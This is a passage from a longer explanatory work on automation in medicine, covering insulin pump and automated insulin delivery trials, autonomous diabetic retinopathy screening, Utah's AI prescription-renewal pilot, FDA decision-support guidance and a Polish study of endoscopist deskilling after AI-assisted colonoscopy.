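A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and sounds an alarm when it is too low or too high. Many wearers also have an insulin pump, which delivers fast-acting insulin under the skin at a steady background rate, and they add an extra dose at meals. If the sensor only sounds an alarm, the system is advisory, and the wearer has to correct low glucose by eating sugar or turning the pump down.

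A pump that suspends insulin stops delivery for up to two hours when glucose falls to a set limit, without requiring the user to confirm. Later versions stop delivery earlier, when software predicts low glucose.

Automated insulin delivery goes further by raising the dose as well as lowering it. The algorithm studied in *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026) changes the rate every 8 to 12 minutes. Most current products are "hybrid" systems, according to the review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. They control the background insulin, but the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, and people often misjudge the amount or forget. A fully automated system handles meals too.

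### The ASPIRE In-Home trial

The ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013), compared pumps that warn with pumps that also act. The researchers recruited people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes who had used a pump for more than six months. Everyone first wore a sensor with an ordinary pump for two weeks, and only those who had at least two night-time lows could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned 121 patients to a pump with automatic suspension and 126 to a pump without it, for three months. Both groups used the same type of sensor. Patients with the suspending pump had to keep the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., and nearly always set it to act at 70 mg/dL.

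| Night-time result | With automatic suspension | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose events per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an event (mg/dL below 65 × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Share of readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The size of an event is its average depth below 65 mg/dL multiplied by its length in minutes, so an hour spent 15 mg/dL below that line would count as 900. Events were 37.5% smaller and less frequent with automatic suspension. Multiplying size by frequency gives a total weekly exposure of roughly 1,470 with suspension and 3,450 without it, a reduction of about 57%. Over a ten-hour night, the share of readings below 70 mg/dL works out to 36 minutes with suspension and an hour without it.

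Bergenstal and colleagues counted a low as an event only if it lasted more than 20 minutes and the patient had not touched the pump around that time, for instance to enter a finger-prick result or change the dose. The main result therefore covers lows that patients were not dealing with on the pump, when an alarm is least useful. But the share of readings below 70, which includes every low, also fell.

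The length of the suspensions gives an estimate of how often patients left the pump to act alone. At night, 43% ended within five minutes, presumably because the patient woke and restarted the insulin, while about 20% ran for the full two hours. These 1,444 two-hour suspensions amounted to nearly one per patient per week, and 111 of the 121 patients had at least one.

Stopping insulin left average glucose slightly higher afterwards, but still within the target range. Four hours after a night-time low began, it averaged 162 mg/dL in the suspension group and 140 in the other. Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, hardly changed in either group, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

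Four patients without automatic suspension and none with it had severe low blood sugar, meaning an episode that caused a coma or seizure or needed medical help. Four cases are too few to rule out chance. In one of them the sensor never read below 76, so a pump set to act at 70 would have kept delivering insulin. A pump that acts can miss a problem just as an alarm can, because both depend on the sensor.

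The trial also allows a rough check for complacency. Patients with automatic suspension cut their finger-prick tests from 6.2 to 5.6 a day, and the others cut theirs from 5.9 to 5.3. Both groups dropped by 0.6 tests a day, so there is no sign that patients checked less because the pump could act, at least over three months.

Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial, and its staff helped analyse the data. Every patient was prone to low blood sugar at night, so other people would probably benefit less.

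### Sleeping through the alarm

Other research also suggests that alarms fail at night. Dagens Diabetes' *Preventing Nocturnal Hypoglycemia with CGM Alarms* cites earlier studies in which 71% of young people did not respond to night-time low-glucose alarms, although the figure may count alarms rather than people. The review *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that an alarm may disturb the wearer's partner more than the wearer. A 14-year-old interviewed for *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system* had slept through the first alarm several times and woken only when it got louder. She was not worried, because the system would already have stopped her insulin.

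Making alarms louder or more frequent can also do harm. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* covers research in which about 70% of parents and caregivers of children with glucose monitors rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Many people give alarm fatigue as a reason for abandoning the sensor, which leaves them without any warning.

A device that both warns and acts can create a new kind of error. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes people who respond to a predictive alarm by eating carbohydrate although the pump has already suspended insulin. Either response would have been reasonable alone, but together they raise glucose too high.

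### Pumps that adjust the dose all day

Most of the early evidence on automated insulin delivery came from type 1 diabetes. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), 319 adults who took insulin for type 2 diabetes either switched to an automated system or kept their previous method for 13 weeks. Everyone wore a glucose monitor. The share of time that glucose stayed within the target range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system and from 51% to 52% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours a day. HbA1c fell by 0.6 percentage points more with automation.

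The comparison group could see their glucose levels and still did worse, so information alone does not explain the gain. The pump itself might explain part of it, since patients who had been injecting insulin both switched equipment and handed over decisions. One patient using the automated system had an episode of severe hypoglycemia. Tandem Diabetes Care, the pump's manufacturer, funded the trial.

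*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of ten randomised trials with 786 people, found a larger average gain in time in range, of 22 percentage points.

Researchers have also tested how much the user's remaining job, entering meals, contributes to glucose control. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, had adults with type 1 diabetes use an open-source system with meal entries for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned 73 of them to continue or stop entering meals. After another 12 weeks, time in range was 69% with meal entries and 66% without. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points lower without entries, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Stopping meal entries could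 therefore make no difference or reduce time in range by as much as an hour and a half a day.

A halfway option is to enter a rough meal size instead of counting carbohydrate. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 46 people aged 12 to 20 tried both methods for three months each. Time in range was 69.9% with preset meal sizes and 70.7% with counting, well within the five-point loss the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

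Insulin pump systems that don't require users to enter their meals are now reaching patients. CamAPS Liberty, an app feature for people with type 1 diabetes, gained European approval in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

### Software that advises doctors on doses

Software can also recommend insulin doses for a doctor to approve. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. In one group, an AI read each patient's records every morning and recommended doses for the next 24 hours, which doctors reviewed on their rounds. In the other group, specialists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses themselves. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range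 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the software, and the researchers had set 6 points worse as the limit.

Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations (98.9%), a far higher share than the Dane County judge followed. With so few rejections, the advisory system worked much like an acting system with a confirmation step. The results suggest that the advice was generally good, but nobody inserted wrong doses to test whether the doctors would catch them. The trial also cannot show whether the doctors' review improved on simply giving the recommended doses.

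Automated advice has also worked for slower decisions outside hospital. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, an app gave 84 adults with type 1 diabetes either weekly dose recommendations or an ordinary dose calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c was 0.4 points lower with the recommendations. In a six-month trial of 108 young people by Nimri and colleagues, summarised in *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, automated advice on pump settings was no worse than physicians' advice.

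None of these trials compared giving an algorithm's doses as advice with delivering the same doses automatically. Ranking their results against each other would also be misleading, because a hospital patient eating standard meals is easier to keep in range than a teenager at home. ASPIRE comes closest to a direct test, but it covers only one action. The results suggest that advice can work when a doctor or patient reviews doses once a day or once a week, but works much less well when somebody has to respond within minutes, day and night.

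### Why insulin suits an acting system

Feedback in insulin dosing is fast. The sensor soon shows whether glucose is moving the right way, and the algorithm can revise a poor dose within minutes. The hospital software revised its doses once a day, and a bail court may wait months to see how a released person behaves. An AI that diagnoses eye disease or renews a prescription without a clinician's approval is not corrected this quickly either.

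Insulin takes longer to act than the sensor takes to detect a change in glucose. Royston and colleagues point out that insulin delivered after a meal has already raised glucose often cannot prevent the peak. Hybrid systems still require users to enter meals mainly because users know a meal is coming before the sensor can detect its effect.

The range of actions is also narrow, since a pump can only give more insulin, less or none. This makes its behaviour easier to test but limits what it can correct. When glucose is low, the pump can stop insulin to avoid making it worse, but it cannot give the patient sugar. In ASPIRE, glucose was still below 70 mg/dL after 33% of the full two-hour suspensions at night.

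Hard limits reduce the damage from a wrong reading. The sensors in ASPIRE differed from reference measurements by 13.6% on average, so some suspensions must have been unnecessary. A needless pause of up to two hours does little harm. Pumps that can also increase the dose need a limit on the amount of insulin as well as on the length of a pause, because an overdose can be dangerous much sooner than a pause.

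An acting system is safer still if it has a safe fallback. When the algorithm that Royston and colleagues studied stops running, the pump returns to a background rate the user set in advance. This helps if the sensor or software fails, but not if a tube is blocked or the pump breaks. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so when delivery stops, the user soon has no insulin working in their body. They then have to rely on their own skill to notice the problem, test for ketones (the acids that cause ketoacidosis) and inject insulin by hand.

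### Coping when the device fails

*Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026), a position statement by European and American diabetes associations, argues, much as Bainbridge did, that automation reduces how much a person needs to understand about diabetes only if the technology always works. It doesn't always work, and someone who doesn't understand ketone testing may do too little in response to a fault and come to further harm. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) likewise warns that people with type 2 diabetes who use these systems will need to be attentive and able to solve problems.

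Evidence on whether users lose these skills is thin. It consists mostly of interviews, one-off tests and device records, and none of it measures how well users perform when they return to manual control.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nefs, 2022) reviewed reports that some users forgot key tasks or became worse at counting carbohydrates, and that others dreaded having to manage without the system again. Clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* had the same worry about users who must suddenly return to injections. These accounts show that deskilling is a plausible problem, but not how common or severe it is.

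Nefs also describes people who rely on the system too little. Some enter carbohydrates they have not eaten to make the pump deliver more insulin. People who had managed their glucose successfully before they got the system found it especially hard to give up control.

The longest record comes from Royston and colleagues, who followed 48 young hybrid-system users for up to four years after diagnosis. The typical number of meal doses fell from 5.5 a day in the first three months to 3.7 in the last six, and their share of total insulin fell from 58% to 34%. The algorithm made up part of the difference with extra background insulin, but time in range still dropped from 81% to 65%.

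Skipped meal doses are consistent with complacency, since the system usually compensates for them, but they do not prove that the young people could no longer calculate a dose. Some decline in glucose control was likely anyway, because puberty increases the need for insulin and the body's remaining insulin production fades after diagnosis. The analysis left out the original trial's participants who had used standard insulin therapy, so it cannot separate these causes. And because the young people started on the system within weeks of diagnosis, any gap in their skill might reflect a failure to learn rather than deskilling.

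A study cited in *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* tested pump users' ability and found that one in five could not work out the carbohydrate in a food from its label, and one in five could not calculate a meal dose. The study did not establish whether they had ever been able to. The SMASH result suggests that poor counting matters little while an automated system is running, so ordinary glucose records might not reveal the problem until the system fails.

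Even someone who knows how to manage without a pump may need long-acting insulin to replace the steady background supply if it fails. T1D Exchange's *Do you know what to do if your insulin pump malfunctions* reports that only 54% of patients seen at the Barbara Davis Center, a diabetes centre, in part of 2021 had an active prescription for it. The centre changed its procedures, partly by prompting staff to give patients written dose instructions, and by May 2022 the figure was 70%.

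## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a clinician's sign-off

Software in American medicine now also makes decisions whose errors are not corrected as quickly as an insulin pump corrects a poor dose. Some clinics use software to decide, without a clinician's approval, whether a person with diabetes has an eye disease that needs a specialist. In Utah, an AI renews prescriptions under a plan in which physicians check every renewal at first and only a sample later.

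Removing the clinician's sign-off removes the automation bias that misled radiologists and physicians in earlier sections, because no clinician is deciding whether to accept the software's recommendation. But the software's mistakes then reach patients, including those a clinician would have caught.

### From a photograph to a referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, as Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. People with diabetes need regular screening because they often notice nothing until the damage is advanced.

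With autonomous screening, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both retinas. The software checks whether the pictures are clear enough to judge, then looks for signs of "more than mild" retinopathy. The clinic refers patients to an eye specialist if the result is positive or the pictures stay unclear. Everyone else returns for the next routine screening, usually a year later. A specialist can discover a false alarm, but nobody rechecks the eyes of patients the software cleared.

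IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was the first system of this kind authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA based that decision on a trial of 900 patients in primary-care offices, summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The software correctly identified 87.2% of the patients with disease and 90.7% of those without it.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 of them have the disease, a share chosen only for illustration. At those rates, the software refers 87 of the 100 and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals are false alarms.

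The mammogram readers in Nottingham give a rough idea of how many missed cases a human check might catch. They found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when an AI had failed to mark them. If clinicians did equally well on the 13 missed eye cases, they would find nine without seeing the software's result and five after seeing it. Automation bias would therefore make them miss four of the nine, and without a clinician the other five would be missed too. The benefit of removing the clinician is that the clinic no longer needs somebody to read 1,000 sets of photographs. The estimates of missed cases are only illustrative, because clinicians may not perform the same on retinal photographs as on mammograms.

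### Screening people who would otherwise go unscreened

That trade looks better where few patients would otherwise see a specialist. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral plus education about eye care. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group.

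The study design nearly guaranteed the 100%, because patients had the AI exam while they were already at the clinic. The 22% is more informative. If attendance is unrelated to illness, a perfect specialist who sees 22% of patients will find only about 22 in every 100 cases, while software that examines everyone and detects 87.2% of cases will find about 87.

Finding a case helps only if the patient then gets treatment. In the AI group, 64% of patients with an abnormal result went on to see an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the same 22%, but these patients had just learned that something was wrong, while most of the comparison group had no such warning.

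A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS helps to separate the effect of automation from that of speed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that an AI screened 827 people with diabetes and found that 275 needed a referral. Researchers randomly assigned these 275 to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for advice until a human had graded the photographs. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in 20. If the gap is real, the benefit came from telling patients on the spot, which a human grader in the room could also do.

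Follow-up attendance can also be higher when the software only advises. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis of six studies, includes an American study in which AI assisted human graders. In that study, 35.5% of 279 patients in the AI group attended a follow-up, compared with 12% of 117 in the group without AI. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

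The strongest argument for removing the clinician is that it frees time. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 clinic days in Bangladesh to run with or without autonomous screening. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on days with the AI, 40% more than the 1.14 on days without it. The measure counts visits, so it would not fall if the software missed disease. Employees of Digital Diagnostics, which sells the software, co-wrote the papers on both this trial and the one with young people.

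### Disease that the software misses

To find out what autonomous screening misses, someone has to re-read the photographs of patients it cleared. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) did this for another product, EyeArt, in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*. They compared its results with those of human graders on stored photographs from 101,710 visits to 404 American primary-care clinics. EyeArt detected 91.3% of the cases that warranted referral, and 98.5% of the more serious cases that might need treatment. Most of what it missed was therefore milder disease, which a screening a year later may still catch in time.

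*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also summarises an evaluation of 30,405 screening episodes in the English screening programme, in which EyeArt detected 95.7% of cases needing referral. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report three newer trials of a system called AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients and a panel of experts as the reference. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

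These studies measure accuracy on one set of patients and cameras. Accuracy may change when a clinic buys a new camera or the company updates the software. When two people read the same images, their disagreements reveal mistakes every day. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that a system with no clinician loses this feedback.

A clinic can replace some of it by having specialists re-read a sample of the photographs the software cleared, but a small sample may not show whether the software has started missing more cases. In the hypothetical clinic, 13 of about 829 cleared patients (roughly 1.6%) have the disease, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two of them. If the software began to miss twice as many, the sample would contain about three, which could easily be chance.

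### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Under state law, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can jointly suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, describes how a chatbot renews prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. It checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a physician who works for Doctronic.

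The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum. The chatbot is allowed to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

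The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how physician review is meant to decrease. The original patient numbers come from Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

| Phase | Physician review | Patients under the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 |
| Two | Every renewal, soon after the chatbot issues it | Next 1,000 |
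| Three | A random sample | Everyone after that |

In phase one the chatbot advises, and the patient gets the drug only if the physician approves. From phase two it acts without prior approval, so a physician who spots a mistake may be too late to stop the patient taking the drug, but can still limit the harm and report the fault.

The threshold for leaving phase one was too low for so many drugs. 250 renewals spread evenly across 192 drugs is about 1.3 per drug. The state has since changed the contract so that each group of medicines needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move to phase two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list.

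Physicians could review 250 renewals per group and still miss a rare but serious mistake. If they find no serious mistakes in n renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 250 renewals, that is 1.2%, or 12 serious mistakes per 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, physicians would have a 78% chance of seeing none in a group's 250 phase-one renewals.

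### Results from the first months

TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. It also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic.

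If phase two had begun at that rate, physicians would not have approved about nine in every 100 automatic renewals. Not all of these would have been dangerous. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months into the pilot, stated that Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

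Automation bias could inflate the 91% agreement rate. Physicians in phase one review renewals that the AI has already recommended, and if they overlook a mistake, their approval counts as agreement. The rate would be 91% if 9% of the recommendations were wrong and physicians caught them all, but also if 18% were wrong and physicians caught half. In the second case, the state would be using biased approvals as evidence that physicians no longer need to approve renewals.

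Doctors disagree with one another too, so the rate at which they agree is a fairer standard for the AI than 100%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But if the reviewers had all seen the AI's recommendation, it may have biased them towards the same answer. A stronger test would have physicians decide before they see the recommendation, or include some deliberately unsuitable renewals among the real ones. The state has started an independent evaluation.

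In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions.

Utah has also approved other pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. In another pilot, which goes beyond renewals, an app from Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams and gels to adults who have not had them before, choosing from pre-approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Every prescription will be reviewed for the first 100 patients. Reviews will then take place daily, after the fact, for 500 patients, and after that a sample will be checked weekly.

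### Liability and the critics

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, though patients can still sue. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money for claims. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to pay for any claims against the two state agencies that signed it.

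In phase one, the named physician approves the renewal. In the later phases, that physician may approve only the rules the chatbot follows and never see a particular renewal. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* lists unresolved accountability among the criticisms in the JAMA Health Forum analysis, along with limited evidence before launch and the need for independent evaluation.

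In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Alan Smith, the board's head, told the Associated Press that its members had learned of the programme from news reports. The state refused, pointing out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board was worried about the chatbot renewing prescriptions without a physician. The state has since met regularly with a board working group.

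Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts told the Associated Press that an AI that prescribes should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. They do not oppose AI prescribing as such.

### Unusual cases and the patient's trust

Without a clinician, the software has to identify the cases it should not decide. An eye system can reject a blurred photograph, but it may miss a disease it wasn't built to detect. A renewal chatbot can escalate when a patient reports a worrying symptom, but not when the patient forgets to mention it or doesn't connect it with the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's health record, which could reveal some of what patients leave out. The slides for the licensing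 board list better access to records among the pilot's improvements.

Utah requires companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly. This matters because a company that wants to save physicians' time has a reason to escalate less. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes such tools will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

Automation bias can also return at the pharmacy. Pharmacists can see that an AI generated a renewal and can send it to a physician. But after months of sound renewals, they may check the AI's renewals less carefully than a doctor's, even though the pharmacist may be the only professional who sees the renewal before the patient takes the drug.

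Patients can also over-rely on screening software. Someone may ignore blurred vision for months because the software found their eyes healthy. Early evidence suggests that patients readily accept automated screening. Keel, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, offered it to 96 patients at Australian diabetes clinics, and 96% were satisfied. Satisfaction helps get people screened, but it does not show whether they understand that an all-clear can be wrong.

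### Where US law draws the line between advice and a device

US law treats some medical software as a device, which the FDA regulates, and exempts some software that only advises. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains its four conditions. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all of them:

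- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on it.

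The guidance discusses automation bias under the fourth condition and describes its errors of commission and omission much as Skitka did. The FDA reasons that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they must act urgently, because they have no time to weigh other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the condition, even if it shows all its reasoning. The FDA also considers how automated the software is.

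In several of the FDA's examples, a small change determines whether the agency intends to enforce device rules for the software. The software in the left-hand column gives a single recommendation, and the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
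| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Suggests treatment or a referral for chronic back pain | Does the same for back pain after an accident |

The FDA's guidance is not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance keeps many of the agency's existing policies.

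The fourth condition is about whether a professional can review the advice, which is easier to establish than whether they will. Eleven of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still approved a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial were not working in an emergency, yet wrong advice lowered their scores. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test how people use their software. A test with planted errors would show whether giving professionals the basis for a recommendation helps them reject a bad one.

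Software that only advises can still be a medical device under the law. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device, although a radiologist decides what to do, and so is software that warns a doctor about a patient's falling glucose. Eye screening software is a device because it analyses images, whether or not a clinician confirms its result. Software that acts cannot use the exemption from device regulation, which covers only recommendations to health professionals.

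Whether Doctronic's chatbot needs the FDA's permission to operate in Utah is unsettled. In phase one, Doctronic could perhaps argue that the chatbot only makes recommendations to physicians. That argument would be much harder in phase two, when the chatbot issues renewals before any physician sees them. Utah can waive only its own rules, and under its agreement with Doctronic, the company must obtain any federal permission it needs. Doctronic's executives regard the chatbot as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

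## Endoscopists working without AI after getting used to it

Nobody tested the unaided skill of the radiologists in the Swedish trial or of insulin pump users, but a Polish study of colonoscopy came much closer to doing so. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while pulling it back. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure.

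The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, an article from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), describes Dutch screening data with ten years of follow-up. The data suggest that even cancers diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from missed polyps.

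The AI analyses the camera's picture and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp. Its role is only advisory, since the endoscopist still decides whether the box contains a polyp, steers the camera and removes the polyp by hand. Any skill lost through using the AI should therefore be in searching for polyps and recognising them.

### A fall in detection on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. Endoscopists therefore worked without AI on some days even after they had begun using it regularly, and they could not save it for patients they expected to be difficult.

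The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced, while endoscopists were learning to use it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

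| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

In colonoscopies done without AI, endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma fell from 0.40 to 0.29, an odds ratio of 0.73. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall.

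It is less clear whether the endoscopists missed anything dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of around half. The detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that can be hard to see and can also lead to cancer.

### Whether AI caused the fall

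The comparison between AI-on and AI-off days is fairly trustworthy because the AI was switched on and off by date, so the patients on those days should be similar. But the main result compares AI-off days with an earlier period, and nobody assigned patients to periods at random. The study also didn't track detection over the same months at clinics without AI.

The patients differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so if the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the overall rate would fall by about two. The adjustment accounted for age only by whether patients were 60 or over. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence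 in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to that group.

Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 complicates the comparison more than any other change. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that a heavier workload and tired doctors could explain the lower detection rate. The figures probably overstate the increase in workload, because they leave out the screening colonoscopies that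 the new patients partly replaced. The waiting-list patients may still differ from earlier patients in ways the researchers did not record.

The results with AI also raise doubts. According to Budzyń and colleagues, a randomised trial of the same product found that it increased detection by about 20%. Applied to the original 28.4%, that increase would give about 34% on days with AI, but the actual rate was 25.3%. If something unrelated to skill, such as a change in patients, had reduced unaided detection to 22.4%, a 20% gain from AI would give 26.9%, which is close to the actual rate. The results therefore fit an outside cause that affected all days alike, but they also fit endoscopists having become less watchful on all days, with or without AI, and the AI making up only part of the loss.

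Budzyń and colleagues instead infer from these figures that deskilling could have lowered the results of the unaided groups in earlier colonoscopy trials and so exaggerated the AI's benefit, as it could have in the Swedish mammography trial. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had been using AI.

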